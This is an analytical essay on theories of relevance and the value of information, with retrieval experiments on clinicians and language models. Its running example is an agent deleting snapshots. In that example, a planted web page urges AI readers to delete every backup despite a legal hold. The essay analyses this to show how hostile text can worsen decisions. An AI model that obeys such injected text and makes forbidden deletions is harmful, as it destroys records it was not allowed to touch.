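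Dan Sperber, an anthropologist, and Deirdre Wilson, a linguist unrelated to Patrick Wilson's project, did count processing effort in their 1986 theory of how listeners understand what speakers mean. They argue that people aim for the greatest cognitive effect for the least effort, so an utterance is more relevant to a listener the more it changes what the listener believes and the less work it takes to process. Effect and effort have no common unit, and the theory compares utterances without scoring them.

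The central kind of effect is a "contextual implication", a conclusion that follows from an utterance and the listener's existing assumptions together, but from neither alone. This is Cooper's two-premise proof with one premise already held by the listener. An utterance can also have an effect by strengthening or overturning an assumption.

Harter (1992), in *Psychological relevance and information science*, applied the theory to document searches. On this view, an information need is the searcher's current state of mind, which changes with each relevant reference found, so a written request is out of date almost as soon as it is written. In an example from his own research, Harter stated his need in a paragraph and then considered some documents he had found in another way. According to Saracevic, the paragraph had not retrieved these documents and could not have done so as written, yet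 on reflection they turned out to be relevant.

The example is weak evidence. One researcher, Harter, judged his own documents after the event, when it is easy to find a connection, and Saracevic pointedly refers to a "rationalization". But the example illustrates a possibility that a study of search results alone would miss, because Harter had obtained the documents another way. Saracevic makes a similar complaint about Sperber and Wilson, who relied on anecdotes in 1986 and cited no experimental tests of their theory in the 1995 second edition.

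Saracevic's main objection is that Harter's account leaves out searching. Harter dwells on how one fixed statement fails to capture a need, but studies had repeatedly observed people changing their queries as they searched. The account also treats every need as vague, although some are quite definite. It began as a criticism of retrieval systems, but Harter never tries to connect it to how they work.

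The first part of that objection is somewhat persuasive for agents, since they can search again once they see Harlow's name in the list. But a weaker form of Harter's point still holds, because nothing in the original request indicates that another search is worth making.

Psychological relevance has a more serious problem as a standard for deciding what to admit. The web page is short, plain and easy to act on. If the model believes it, a great deal changes for very little effort, which makes the page highly relevant on the 1986 version of the theory. The legal email might take more effort and have no effect if the model fails to connect Harlow with the snapshots. It would then be irrelevant on that theory but still relevant on Wilson's account, because the evidence is there whether or not anyone notices it. Psychological relevance may well describe what a reader will attend to, but the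 logical accounts are better for deciding what evidence an agent *ought* to have before deleting a database. The effort a text requires should still count against including it.

### Can a richer idea of topic absorb the objections?

Wilson himself defended topic on practical grounds. According to White, he conceded that indexing writings by their usefulness would require librarians to start from particular problems and ask what each book might contribute to each one. That would take an impossible amount of labour and a lot of guessing about future uses, which people are bad at. By 1978 he also thought that a document's first use is always as a source of information on its own subject, and that any other use depends on someone reading it for that information. A search has to begin with something a system can check, and *Beyond topicality* calls topicality "operationally necessary" but insufficient.

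Xiaoli Huang and Dagobert Soergel, at the University of Maryland, offer a bolder defence of topical relevance. In *Relevance Judges' Understanding of Topical Relevance Types*, they argue that critics have attacked an oversimplified version of it. Most people, they say, take topical relevance to mean a direct match between the overall topic of a document and that of a request. Direct matching is only one of several topical relations, so its failures don't discredit topical relevance as a whole.

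Their material was an archive of interviews with Holocaust survivors, who often describe what happened to them without naming the event a historian is looking for. Graduate students assessed interview segments against real requests from the archive's users, rating each kind of relevance from 0 to 4. By 2006 they had made 27,000 assessments, drawn from 400 interviews and 75 topics. The table below lists each kind of relevance, a counterpart from Dana's company, and Huang and Soergel's view of whether such material is on the topic.

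| Kind | Example from the archive | On the topic? | Counterpart for deleting snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | A survivor tells how a fellow prisoner strengthened their faith, for a request about exactly that | Yes | The current list of snapshots |
| Indirect | A survivor got a false name and escaped from France, for a request about the rescuer Varian Fry | After inference | A storage bill that fell last week, which suggests that someone has already deleted some |
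| Context | The authorities often raided a convent, for a request about hidden children | No | The legal team's email, as an obstacle to deletion |
| Comparison | The Netherlands' reception of survivors, for a request about American Jews' reception of them | Partially | A report on a deletion that went wrong in another department |
| Pointer | The name of an organisation, for a request about medical experiments | No | A note that the legal team keeps a register of such orders |

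This improves on matching because it shows a searcher what else to look for, and it explains why looking is laborious with current tools. Someone who wants the background to the attacks of 11 September 2001 can't ask a search engine for "context". They have to think of a particular event or person to search for. Huang and Soergel also argue that reasoning back from an effect to its cause is generally safer than reasoning forward, because there are fewer possibilities.

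Huang and Soergel interviewed four of the judges two to three months after the judges' first summer of work. All four said they had been unaware of the non-direct kinds of relevance before and now valued them. But they found indirect relevance hard to apply. One remembered using it only once or twice, while another put it at perhaps a fifth of all results. The direct score also dominated their overall rating in most cases. As in Barry's study, the results are limited because the judges assessed only what their own searches had found. The project tested people's judgements, not whether any search system could find material with the other kinds of relevance.

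The richer notion rescues the topical view only if the topic is chosen well. If the topic is deleting old snapshots, the legal email is context, which Huang and Soergel would use to support an argument but not as its basis. That is far too weak for Dana, because the email is the whole reason to stop. If the topic is which snapshots must be kept, the email comes much closer to direct evidence. The classification therefore depends on first finding the right question, which is the difficulty that Cooper's definition left open.

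The third column of the table is harder to answer. It shows that two of the five kinds of "topical" relevance are not on the topic, by the defenders' own account. One judge described context as anything that might be remotely related, and Huang and Soergel acknowledge that any document is related to any topic if the relation is stretched far enough. Huang (2009) has since distinguished 227 topical relationships in *Relevance, Rhetoric, and Argumentation*. A notion this broad can accommodate nearly every counterexample, but it gives an agent with room for three items little help in choosing them.

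This disagreement is partly about what "topical" means. Huang and Soergel present Cooper and Wilson as their predecessors in defining topical relevance. They have a point, since Mizzaro reports that by 1973 Cooper was equating logical relevance with topicality and contrasting both with utility. If "topical" means "able to serve as evidence for an answer", then the legal email is topical and the critics have no objection to topicality. But defenders who use that definition concede the critics' point that a text matters because of its role in reasoning towards a conclusion. Cosine similarity doesn't measure that role, even if we call it topicality.

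Relevance is still connected to subject matter, but more weakly. In a consistent minimal premise set, a chain of shared terms links every premise to the answer. Logicians can prove this for first-order logic without an identity sign, because premises that share no term with the answer or with the other premises can always be dropped. The email shares "Harlow" with the list, and the list shares "snapshot 12" with the question. Each link is a topical match, even though the email and the question have no topic in common. An agent could follow such a chain one search at a time if the texts use the same names and the agent keeps searching.

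Dana's earlier request to be asked before anything irreversible is harder to reach in this way. It doesn't mention a customer or a snapshot. It applies to the task because deleting a snapshot is irreversible, which may be so obvious to everyone at the company that nobody ever wrote it down.

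## Can relevance be defined by its effect on a decision?

Cooper's 1971 logical definition of relevance depends on someone asking a question. One could instead call a text relevant if having it leads to a better outcome.

Two years later, Cooper himself proposed judging a retrieval system by what its output is worth to the person using it (*On selecting a measure of retrieval effectiveness*, 1973). He argued that the user's own estimate of that worth would be a near-ideal measure if someone could quantify it properly. The sequel, *On selecting a measure of retrieval effectiveness part II* (1973), suggests measuring this worth in the "utiles (e.g. dollars)" that users would have given up to use the system. Cooper conceded that such an evaluation was impractical and outlined compromises that rest on simplifying assumptions. He thought that the more plausible a measure's assumptions are, the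 better the measure.

Besides being impractical, judging a search by the user's satisfaction is unreliable because users don't know what the search missed. Dana might well have paid for the search in the snapshot example, which returned three items about deleting snapshots or backups, without knowing about the email it missed. In *Is User Satisfaction a Hobgoblin?*, Soergel replied to Cooper that improvement in the user's performance of the task measures utility much better than satisfaction does. This changes the importance of recall, the share of relevant items that a search finds. Cooper thought recall was meaningless by itself as a measure of performance, while Soergel argued that it is unimportant or even harmful in many searches but vital in others. It is vital for Dana's deletion because an agent that finds four out of five orders to keep records can still destroy the records covered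 by the fifth.

### Relevance to a goal

Birger Hjørland, a professor of knowledge organisation in Copenhagen, put the task into the definition itself. He first published the definition with Sejer Christensen in 2002 and later defended it in *A rejoinder to Nicolaisen’s refutation of Hjørland’s relevance definition* (2017). Something, A, is relevant to a task if it "increases the likelihood of accomplishing the goal (G)" that the task implies. In symbols:

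$$P(G\mid\text{with }A)>P(G\mid\text{without }A)$$

A can be a text, an idea, a drug or any other tool. Hjørland's example is a patient with scurvy, which is caused by a lack of vitamin C. Vitamin C tablets are relevant to the treatment and vitamin B tablets are not. The patient may believe the opposite, but that doesn't change which tablets work. Hjørland therefore calls relevance objective and holds that a document can be relevant before anyone thinks it is.

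In *The foundation of the concept of relevance*, Hjørland (2010) agrees with Patrick Wilson that situational relevance is not a matter of psychology, but he relies on knowledge of the subject to decide what is relevant. For example, whether a drug helps against a disease is a question for medicine, and interviewing patients about their criteria won't answer it. Hjørland calls this "the subject knowledge view" and complains that information scientists had almost entirely neglected it since 1975, when Saracevic declared it the most fundamental perspective on relevance.

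### Nothing is relevant, or everything is

Jeppe Nicolaisen tried to refute the definition in *The problem of probability*. He argued that anyone who says A raises a probability needs some warrant for saying so, and that the available warrants lead to absurd results.

Suppose the warrant for the rule that vitamin C cures scurvy is experience. Doctors have seen it cure a finite number of patients, but the rule covers an unlimited number. Nicolaisen, following the philosopher Alan Chalmers, divides the finite number by infinity and gets a probability of zero for the rule. It follows that vitamin C doesn't raise the probability of a cure and is irrelevant to scurvy, and by the same reasoning nothing is relevant to anything.

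A database holds a finite number of documents, which avoids the division by infinity but makes too many documents relevant. In a lottery with 1,000 tickets and one prize, picking any ticket raises the chance of winning from zero to 1 in 1,000, so every ticket is relevant. If a database contains one useful document and nobody knows which it is, every document in it is relevant for the same reason. Scientific consensus could serve as the warrant instead, but Nicolaisen thinks it would have to be complete, and scientists rarely agree completely.

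Hjørland replies that Nicolaisen has confused defining relevance with measuring it. For example, two systematic reviews of mammography reached opposite conclusions about whether screening is likely to work, but both sides defined it as relevant if it makes women less likely to die of breast cancer. Hjørland also compares the argument from infinity to the legendary proof that bumblebees can't fly.

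He is right about infinity, and the argument also has a simpler flaw. Hjørland's definition requires only a claim about the next patient, who could still be very likely to recover even if the probability that vitamin C cures every case of scurvy were zero.

His answer to the lottery is less complete. Hjørland says that drawing documents at random may be a relevant strategy if the alternative is not to search, but that this doesn't make every document relevant. This works if "likelihood" refers to what each document would actually do, since only one of them would help. But he also wants people to estimate the likelihood from the best available knowledge, and by that standard all 1,000 tickets look the same. An agent that hasn't yet opened the legal team's email doesn't know whether it would help, so it can only go by how likely that seems.

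Nicolaisen's lottery example is a stronger objection to Hjørland's definition. In it, one of 500 red tickets wins and 400 of 500 green tickets win. Anyone with a single pick should take a green one, for a chance of 4 in 5 instead of 1 in 500. Under Hjørland's definition the two colours are equally relevant, because either is better than not playing. Separating the definition of relevance from its measurement doesn't answer this objection, because everyone knows the chances exactly. Counting only the best choice as relevant would make the winning red ticket irrelevant, and finding the best choice would require knowing nearly every probability.

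The objection about degrees therefore still holds, and figures that Hjørland himself reproduces show why it matters. In a trial on peptic ulcers, 230 of 250 patients recovered with antibiotics, 80 of 250 with a placebo, and 30 of 250 without treatment. Both the antibiotics and the placebo increase the chance of a cure, so both are relevant. But a doctor would want to know that the antibiotics add 80 percentage points and the placebo adds 20.

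This defect is easy to fix by measuring how much an item raises the chance of success, not just whether it does. An agent with room for only three items needs that measurement anyway, since thousands of records might each raise the chance very slightly.

### When the goal is wrong or incomplete

A bigger increase in the chance of reaching a goal is not always worth having. Hjørland discusses Ritt Bjerregaard, a former Danish minister and mayor of Copenhagen, who refused preventive chemotherapy after a cancer operation. Her doctor had put the risk of a new cancer at 20% and said the treatment could reduce it by 5%, which could mean a fall to 15% or only to 19%. The treatment would have taken half a year, and surgeons could not have reversed her stoma until a month after that.

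The chemotherapy is relevant if the goal is to reduce the risk of another cancer, but not if the goal is a reasonable quality of life. Hjørland takes this as support for his definition, because relevance follows logically once the goal is clear. When the goal is unclear, someone has to clarify it first, which he considers more of a psychological problem.

The objectivity he wanted therefore holds only for a given goal. A trial can measure how much the drugs reduce the risk, but not how many good months that reduction is worth. Bjerregaard presumably cared about both survival and quality of life. The definition allows only one goal, which a person either accomplishes or doesn't, so it can't weigh survival against quality of life. Weighing them requires a common scale, which decision theorists call utility.

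If relevant context is whatever makes the goal more likely to be met, a goal that is too narrow gives the wrong results. The obvious reading of Dana's request is that Dana wants storage freed. On that reading, the legal team's email counts as irrelevant, because an agent that has read it will delete fewer snapshots, and the web page that urges readers to delete every backup counts as relevant.

| Item | Goal: free some storage | Goal: free what storage the company and Dana allow |
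|---|---|---|
| A: outdated guide | Irrelevant, its steps no longer work | Irrelevant, for the same reason |
| D: web page | Relevant, an agent that obeys it deletes more | Irrelevant, it invites a forbidden deletion |
| C: current list | Relevant | Relevant |
| E: Dana's earlier request | Irrelevant, asking may lead to a refusal | Relevant |
| B: legal team's email | Irrelevant, it stops some deletions | Relevant |

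The fuller goal gives the right answers because it lets the agent succeed without deleting anything. If every old snapshot held Harlow records, leaving the disk full would be correct. But Dana's request doesn't state the fuller goal's conditions, and who is entitled to set them is a separate question.

A fair comparison keeps the facts the same and varies only what the agent knows. The email is bad news because it lowers any reader's estimate of how much storage the agent can free, but the legal team's order applied before the agent read about it. If the order covers a snapshot, an agent with the email leaves that snapshot alone, while an agent without the email destroys it.

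### The value of information

Nicolaisen offered no better definition, arguing that a critic doesn't have to, and Hjørland later complained about the lack of an alternative. Decision theorists had worked out a good candidate half a century earlier. Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, described it in 1966 as the value of information. It is the expected result of choosing after learning something, minus the expected result of choosing without it:

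$$\text{VOI}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_a\,\mathbb{E}[U(a)\mid x]\Big]-\max_a\,\mathbb{E}[U(a)]$$

Here *a* is an action the agent could take, *U*(*a*) is the utility of that action's result, and *x* is what the agent might learn. The agent doesn't know *x* in advance, so the first term averages over the possible values of *x*, weighted by their probability.

Suppose the only doubt about a single snapshot is whether a legal hold, an order to preserve records, applies to it. Deleting the snapshot gains 10 if there is no hold and loses 200 if there is one. Keeping it gains 0. The chance of a hold is 0.02.

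| Policy | No hold (probability 0.98) | Hold (probability 0.02) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete without checking | 10 | −200 | 9.8 − 4 = 5.8 |
| Keep without checking | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learn the truth, then choose | 10 (delete) | 0 (keep) | 9.8 |

Without checking, the agent does best to delete, for an expected gain of 5.8. With the answer, its expected gain is 9.8, so the answer is worth 4.0. All of that value comes from the one case in fifty where the answer prevents a loss of 200. The agent should be willing to give up as much as 4.0, in the same units as the gains, to get the answer. Cooper also wanted to measure utility by a price, which was what users would have paid for a service they had already used. The value here depends instead on what the agent could learn and what it would then do.

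A search of the archive is usually less reliable than this. If it finds nine out of ten holds and never reports one that doesn't exist, the agent can expect 9.4 and the search is worth 3.6.

The outdated guide had the highest similarity score in Dana's store. For this choice it is worth 0, because it contains nothing about holds and the agent would make the same choice after reading it. Any other text that can't change the choice is also worth 0, however similar it is to the request.

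Some texts about holds are also worth 0. Deleting remains the better choice until the chance of a hold exceeds 1 in 21, or about 4.8%. Suppose the agent could look for a memo about a lawsuit, which may not exist. Finding it would double the odds of a hold, raising the chance from 2% to 3.9%. The agent would delete the snapshot whether or not it found the memo, so looking for it gains nothing. Wilson would still call the memo relevant, since it changes a probability that matters to Dana. A second, independent memo of the same strength would raise the chance to 7.5%, and the agent would then keep the snapshot. The two memos therefore have value together even though each is worth 0 alone, much as the premises in Cooper's proof settle something only in combination.

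Value also depends on what the agent already knows. Once it has read the legal email, a forwarded copy has a value of 0. But Cooper's logical definition would count all ten copies as relevant. *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar idea, "information utility", the marginal value of new information for the task given the agent's current state of reasoning.

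The calculation covers only the actions on its list. Suppose the agent could also move the snapshot to cheap archive storage, which is worth 8 whether or not a hold applies. Archiving is better than deleting without checking, so knowing whether a hold applies is then worth only 1.96, because the agent could expect 9.96 with the answer and 8 without it. A note that mentioned the archive would be worth 2.2 to an agent that hadn't thought of it, but a calculation limited to deleting and keeping would not include this value. Dana's earlier request is partly like that note, because it adds the option of asking.

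### Stakes, and where the numbers come from

An agent could instead follow a simpler rule, such as going ahead whenever it is at least 95% sure that no hold applies. It is 98% sure here, so it would delete the snapshot. It would do the same if the loss from a mistake were only 5, although knowing the truth would then be worth just 0.1. The rule gives the same result in both cases because the agent's confidence is the same, even though the answer is worth forty times as much in the first case.

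Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, criticise existing agents for relying on brittle confidence thresholds or neglecting the stakes. They had agents weigh the expected gain from asking the user a question against the mental effort of answering it, and tested this on 20 Questions, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The method consistently matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, by up to 1.36 points of utility when questions took a lot of effort to answer. These agents were choosing questions to ask a person, but the same calculation applies to choosing texts from a store.

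Somebody still has to supply the probabilities and utilities. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) introduces a test of whether agents ask people for the facts a decision depends on. It writes each decision as an optimisation problem, so a solver can compute exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision, and nobody has to judge whether a question was worth asking. This overcomes Cooper's difficulty with measurement, but only because the researchers built the problems, whereas nobody at Dana's company has written down how bad it would be to lose a snapshot.

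A wrong probability can make the calculation badly misleading. If one snapshot in ten is under a hold but the agent believes it is one in fifty, it will keep deleting without checking and lose 11 on average. A reliable check would improve its average result by 20, but the agent would calculate a benefit of only 4. An overconfident agent therefore undervalues information that would correct it. Hjørland's appeal to the best available knowledge helps here because it gives a standard for the agent's probabilities, which the formula doesn't contain.

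### Why not read everything?

For an ideal reasoner, information never has negative value, leaving aside the time or money spent getting it. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A bettor could work out a horse's chances from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact and many others. On one theory of probability, both figures are correct relative to their evidence, so Ayer asked why the bettor should prefer the one based on more evidence. Good answered that a bettor who uses more evidence can expect to do at least as well. Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in an unpublished note in the 1920s, Janina Hosiasson published a related argument in 1931, and Leonard Savage proved a version in 1954.

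The proof compares two orders of doing things. Let *f*(*a*,*k*) be the probability of finding *k* multiplied by the expected utility of action *a* given that finding. Then:

$$\sum_k\max_a f(a,k)\;\ge\;\max_a\sum_k f(a,k)$$

On the left, the agent learns the finding and then picks the best action for it. On the right, it picks a single action to cover all possible findings. For the snapshot, deleting contributes 9.8 from the case without a hold and −4 from the case with one, while keeping contributes 0 from each. The left side takes the better action in each case, which gives 9.8 + 0 = 9.8. The right side takes the action with the larger total, which is deleting, at 9.8 − 4 = 5.8. An agent that learns the finding first can't expect to do worse, because it can always ignore the finding and do what it would have done anyway. The two sides are equal if the same action is best whatever the agent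 finds.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms lists the proof's assumptions. The evidence must be free. Observing must not change the thing observed, as it does in an Abbott and Costello film when Costello lights a match to make sure he has kept it dry. Asking the legal team about a snapshot could have a similar effect if the question prompts them to impose a hold. The agent must also be certain that it will update its beliefs by the rules of probability and then choose the best action. Skyrms's example of someone who fails to choose the best action is a compulsive loser, who updates correctly and then deliberately makes the worst choice.

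The theorem also assumes Savage's decision theory, in which the probability of each possible state of the world does not depend on the agent's action. It fails in evidential decision theory, which evaluates an action partly by what it is evidence for. In Newcomb's problem, an experimenter puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box if a test predicts that you will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. You may also take a second box that visibly contains $1,000. According to Skyrms, an evidential decision theorist would presumably refuse a free look inside the opaque box, because after looking they would take both boxes whatever they saw, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty. This exception hardly matters to Dana, because deleting a snapshot is not normally evidence about whether a hold applies to it.

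Skyrms extends the theorem to less orderly kinds of learning, provided the agent trusts its future beliefs in advance. Roughly, if the agent now supposes that it will later give some statement *q* a probability of *r*, it must now regard *r* as the right probability on that supposition:

$$P(q\mid P_{\text{later}}(q)=r)=r$$

This is a demanding requirement for an agent that reads web pages. If someone wrote a page to convince AI models that backups are useless, the agent's confidence after reading it may reflect the writer's skill rather than the usefulness of backups. In that case, the theorem gives the agent no reason to expect a benefit from reading the page.

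Good also applied his theorem to evidence a person already has. Consulting a stored record is itself an observation, so an ideal reasoner should keep consulting its records as long as doing so uses negligible resources. If Dana's agent were such a reasoner, it should read the company's entire archive. Filtering by similarity, or by any better standard, would leave it no better off and possibly worse off. Selection therefore needs a justification, and the obvious ones are that reading uses resources and that models reason imperfectly.

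The effort of reading can justify an agent in being very selective. If looking up the snapshot in a complete register of holds reduces the agent's payoff by 0.5, the agent still gains 3.5 overall, but if reading the whole archive reduces it by 50, the agent loses 46 overall. Heesen (2014), in *How Much Evidence Should One Collect?*, analyses a simple model in which it is rational to collect only a very small amount of evidence before treating a question as settled.

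### Expected and realised value

Good's theorem concerns expected value, which can differ greatly from the result in a particular case. In 49 of 50 cases, Dana's agent will find no hold, delete the snapshot as it would have anyway, and gain nothing from checking. In the other case, it avoids a loss of 200. A developer who judged the check by its usual result would probably remove it. Genuine evidence can even lead to a worse result in a particular case. The agent might find an email about a hold that the legal team has since lifted, keep the snapshot, and miss out on a gain of 10.

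Torsell finds both kinds of value in Hosiasson's article. In one argument, Hosiasson shows that a rational bettor will actually gain at least as much over a series of bets with more evidence as with less, provided the bettor's probabilities match the real frequencies. In the other, she drops that strong assumption and concludes only that the bettor's *expected* gains are at least as large.

Even on average, an actual reader may get less from a text than an ideal one would. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Memory in Language Agents*, distinguish the potential value of a memory *M* from the value that a given reader π realises:

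$$V^*(M)=R^*(\varnothing)-R^*(M)\qquad V_\pi(M)=R(\pi,\varnothing)-R(\pi,M)$$

*R* is the expected loss, the star marks the lowest loss any permitted reader could achieve, and ∅ means no memory. Potential value can't be negative if readers can always ignore the memory, but realised value can be, because a particular reader may use the memory badly.

In the paper's example, an agent has to predict whether project Quince is complete, whether project Rue has a valid audit receipt, and whether a joint release called Verbena can go ahead, which requires both. The first two conditions are independent, and each has a probability of one half. A mistake about Quince or Rue adds 1/4 to the loss, and a mistake about Verbena adds 1/2. Without any memory, the best possible plan has an average loss of 3/8. A memory that records only Quince's status lets an ideal reader reduce this to 1/4, so its potential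 value is 1/8. But a reader that falls back on a default plan whenever either fact is missing still has an average loss of 3/8, so the memory has no value for that reader even though it contains useful information.

The web page in Dana's store could even make the agent's decision worse. Suppose the agent already has the legal email, knows whether the hold applies, and has an expected result of 9.8. The page contains nothing about holds, so an ideal reader would neither gain nor lose by reading it. If the page leads the actual model to delete half the snapshots that are under a hold, the expected result drops to 7.8. The page then has a potential value of 0 and a realised value of −2. Only experiments can show how often language models make this kind of mistake.

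## Does on-topic material lead to better answers?

A text on the right subject can fail to help its reader, or even leave them worse off. To find out how often this happens, researchers have had readers answer questions with and without the texts a search returned. Many of the early experiments tested people on medical questions, which experts can often settle.

### What happened when people searched

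In *Factors associated with success in searching MEDLINE and applying evidence* (2002), Hersh, Crabtree and colleagues had 45 medical students and 21 nurse practitioner students answer clinical questions before and after searching MEDLINE, a database of medical literature. Each student received five questions from a pool of 20, each with three possible responses. The students gave 324 usable answers.

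| Group | Correct before searching | Correct after searching | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 32.3% | 51.6% | 19.3 |
| Nurse practitioner students | 31.7% | 34.7% | 3.0 |

Guessing among three responses gives the right answer a third of the time, so neither group did better than chance at first. Afterwards, the medical students scored well above chance and the nurse practitioner students barely above it.

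Precision and recall don't explain the difference. The two groups scored about the same on both, based on relevance judgements by physicians from outside the study, and neither measure was associated with a correct answer. Correct answers were most strongly associated with having been right before the search, experience with MEDLINE's features, the type of question and the student's score on a test of spatial visualisation. That score was strongly associated with which course the student was taking, so the study can't separate the two.

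This is fairly weak evidence that relevance made no difference. The students were volunteers, and each ran different searches on different questions. A student with a hard question may have searched longer and found more but still answered it wrong, which would hide a real benefit.

Outside physicians may also have been the wrong judges of relevance, since searchers might know better what is relevant to them. Coiera and Vickland examined this in 2008 in 227 students who answered health questions before and after a web search. They compared the students' relevance ratings with the outcome and concluded that such ratings may not predict how a search affects a decision. All the students were undergraduates at one Australian university, so this result may not hold for people with more medical knowledge.

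A stronger design gives people search engines of different quality and keeps everything else the same. *Do better search engines really equate to better clinical decisions?* (Van der Vegt, Zuccon and Koopman, 2020) used this design with 16 doctors, 8 nurses and 85 final-year medical students. Each participant answered 16 clinical questions unaided, then answered them again with a search engine and a limit of 3, 6 or 9 minutes per question. One question was whether the drug tamsulosin makes a small stone in the ureter more likely to pass, and the correct answer is yes.

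Participants were not told that the software alternated between two search engines, both covering the same 733,138 articles. One used BM25, a standard formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query. The other was an improved version of the best system in a 2015 medical search test at TREC, a long-running series of public evaluations. On the questions from that test, 48% of the second engine's top ten results were relevant, compared with 36% for BM25.

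Searching raised correct answers from 34% to 54%. But participants finished with 53% correct using BM25 and 54% using the better engine, and the difference in improvement was not significant. The better engine didn't save a significant amount of time either.

The averages hide many changes in both directions. Adding up the results for the two engines gives this table:

| Answer before searching | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards | Total |
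|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 373 | 189 | 562 |
| Wrong | 513 | 578 | 1,091 |

After searching, participants corrected nearly half of their wrong answers but also changed a third of their right answers to wrong ones. Some of those who changed a right answer had probably only guessed it. Even so, participants fell far short of the ideal reasoner in Good's theorem, who can't expect to do worse by using free evidence. The better search engine seemed to reduce these losses when people had only three minutes per question. With it, 10% of all answers went from right to wrong, compared with 16% with BM25. This was the only significant difference between the engines in accuracy or time, so it may be due to chance.

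The effect was small partly because the better engine lost much of its advantage once people typed their own queries. Van der Vegt and colleagues estimated that its advantage in use was only 9%. They based the estimate on "turning point" documents, which a participant rated essential before changing a wrong answer to a right one. They also identified "derailing" documents, which a participant rated essential before answering wrongly, and found that some documents were both.

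They concluded that interpreting documents well mattered more than searching well. In 272 of the 767 wrong answers, the participant had viewed more turning point documents than derailing ones. Their comparison of interpretation with search quality is a little circular, because the measure of interpretation depends partly on whether the participant answered correctly. But when the same document leads one clinician to the right answer and another to the wrong one, that is good evidence that finding the document isn't enough.

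The experiment has other limits. Most participants were students, and nobody answered a second time without searching, so some of the 20-point gain could have come from reconsidering the question. The articles were only about 3% of MEDLINE, and the engines might have differed more on the full database.

Van der Vegt and colleagues review earlier experiments outside medicine that show the same pattern. In 2000, Hersh, Turpin and others had 24 people list as many examples of something as they could find, such as countries that grow wheat. A search engine with 81% better average precision in the laboratory helped them find only 18% more, which was not a significant gain. In 2006, Turpin and Scholer gave 30 students ranked lists of varying quality and found no relation between a list's quality and the time a student took to find one relevant document.

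In these experiments, access to on-topic material usually helped people, but better search results added little. People can compensate for a poor search engine by searching again or skipping bad results. A language model that receives a fixed set of passages can't search again, so retrieval quality could matter more.

### The utility of a context

Language models are easier to test than people in one respect. An experimenter can run the same model twice on the same question, with and without a text, and the second run has no memory of the first. Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald (2025), in *Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?*, use this to define the utility of a whole context as the relative change in the quality of the answer:

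$$U(C)=\frac{Q(\text{answer with }C)-Q(\text{answer without }C)}{Q(\text{answer without }C)}$$

*C* is the passages the retriever returns, and *Q* is the quality of the answer. If an answer scores 0.64 without the passages and 0.71 with them, the utility is 0.07/0.64, or about 11%. A negative utility means the passages made the answer worse.

The questions came from search logs and had no reference answers, but people had judged which passages were relevant to each question. *Q*, the measure of answer quality, is therefore the answer's similarity to the closest passage judged relevant, computed from embeddings of the individual words.

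The model was Llama 3 8B, a small open model. It answered 97 questions with thorough relevance judgements, from TREC tests in 2019 and 2020, and 6,980 questions with about one known relevant passage each. The passages came from a collection of 8.8 million. One retriever was BM25 again, and the other was MonoT5, a neural model that rescored BM25's top 100 results. These are the average utilities on the larger set of questions:

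| Passages in the context | BM25 | MonoT5 | MonoT5, in reverse order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.1% | 9.2% | 8.5% |
| 5 | 6.2% | 9.4% | 8.0% |
| 10 | 7.0% | 9.7% | 6.8% |
| 15 | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.1% |

This model gave better answers with the better retriever at every length. On the smaller sets, contexts with only relevant passages nearly always led to the best answers, while passages the judges had rejected changed answer quality by less than 4% either way.

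The last column shows that the order of the passages affects the answers too, not just their topical relevance. It uses the same passages as the column before, but with the best match last instead of first. With 15 passages, this removed a third of the benefit.

Tian and colleagues then compared the 97 questions with one another. They scored each question's retrieved passages by nDCG, which is higher when relevant texts are nearer the top of the list, and correlated this score with utility. The correlation was positive but small, and it fell as they added passages, even though average utility tended to rise. So a better retriever improved the average answer, but the relevance of the passages for a particular question only weakly predicted how much they would improve that answer.

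They suggest that the correlation falls because longer contexts probably contain more irrelevant passages. Redundancy could also contribute. Once the model has one passage with the necessary facts, four more on the same topic raise the relevance score without adding much to the answer.

Some highly relevant contexts hardly helped, but Tian and colleagues found no evidence that contexts of low relevance produced large gains. This is only weak evidence against Patrick Wilson's view that texts on other subjects can be the most useful ones, because the experiment could hardly have detected such texts. Answers scored higher when they resembled passages that judges had already marked as on topic. If the legal team's email led the model to warn Dana against deleting certain snapshots, the answer would look less like a guide to deleting snapshots and could score lower.

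### Useful to which model?

The clinicians drew different conclusions from the same documents, and language models may do so too. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, define the utility of a single passage *d* for a particular model *L* on a question *q*:

$$u(d;L,q)=\text{Acc}(L(q,d))-\text{Acc}(L(q,\varnothing))$$

Acc is 1 if the model's response contains the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and ∅ means no passage. A passage is useful if its utility *u* is positive, which happens only when the model answers incorrectly without the passage and correctly with it. A passage that only confirms an answer the model already gets right has a utility of 0, however good it is.

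Zhang and colleagues tested every candidate passage in this way for four models: Llama 3.1 8B and three sizes of Qwen3. They then gave each model all the passages that had proved useful to it. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the percentages of correct answers for three of the models were:

| Passages given | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 24.7 | 34.5 |
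| The 20 that a retriever ranked highest | 58.1 | 58.4 | 64.1 |
| Those that people had marked as evidence | 70.5 | 67.3 | 73.6 |
| Those useful to that model | 80.3 | 78.6 | 82.2 |

Choosing well among passages that are mostly on topic thus made a large difference. The last row shows an upper limit, not a usable method, because nobody could find these passages without knowing the correct answers. It is also inflated, because the researchers tested the models on the same questions they had used to choose the passages.

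Passages that help one model often help another, but less. When Zhang and colleagues chose only from the retrieved passages, Qwen3-8B answered 74.6% of the questions correctly with the passages useful to itself and 55.0% with those useful to Llama. They describe useful passages as non-transferable, but the 55.0% score is still more than twice what Qwen3-8B scored without any passages.

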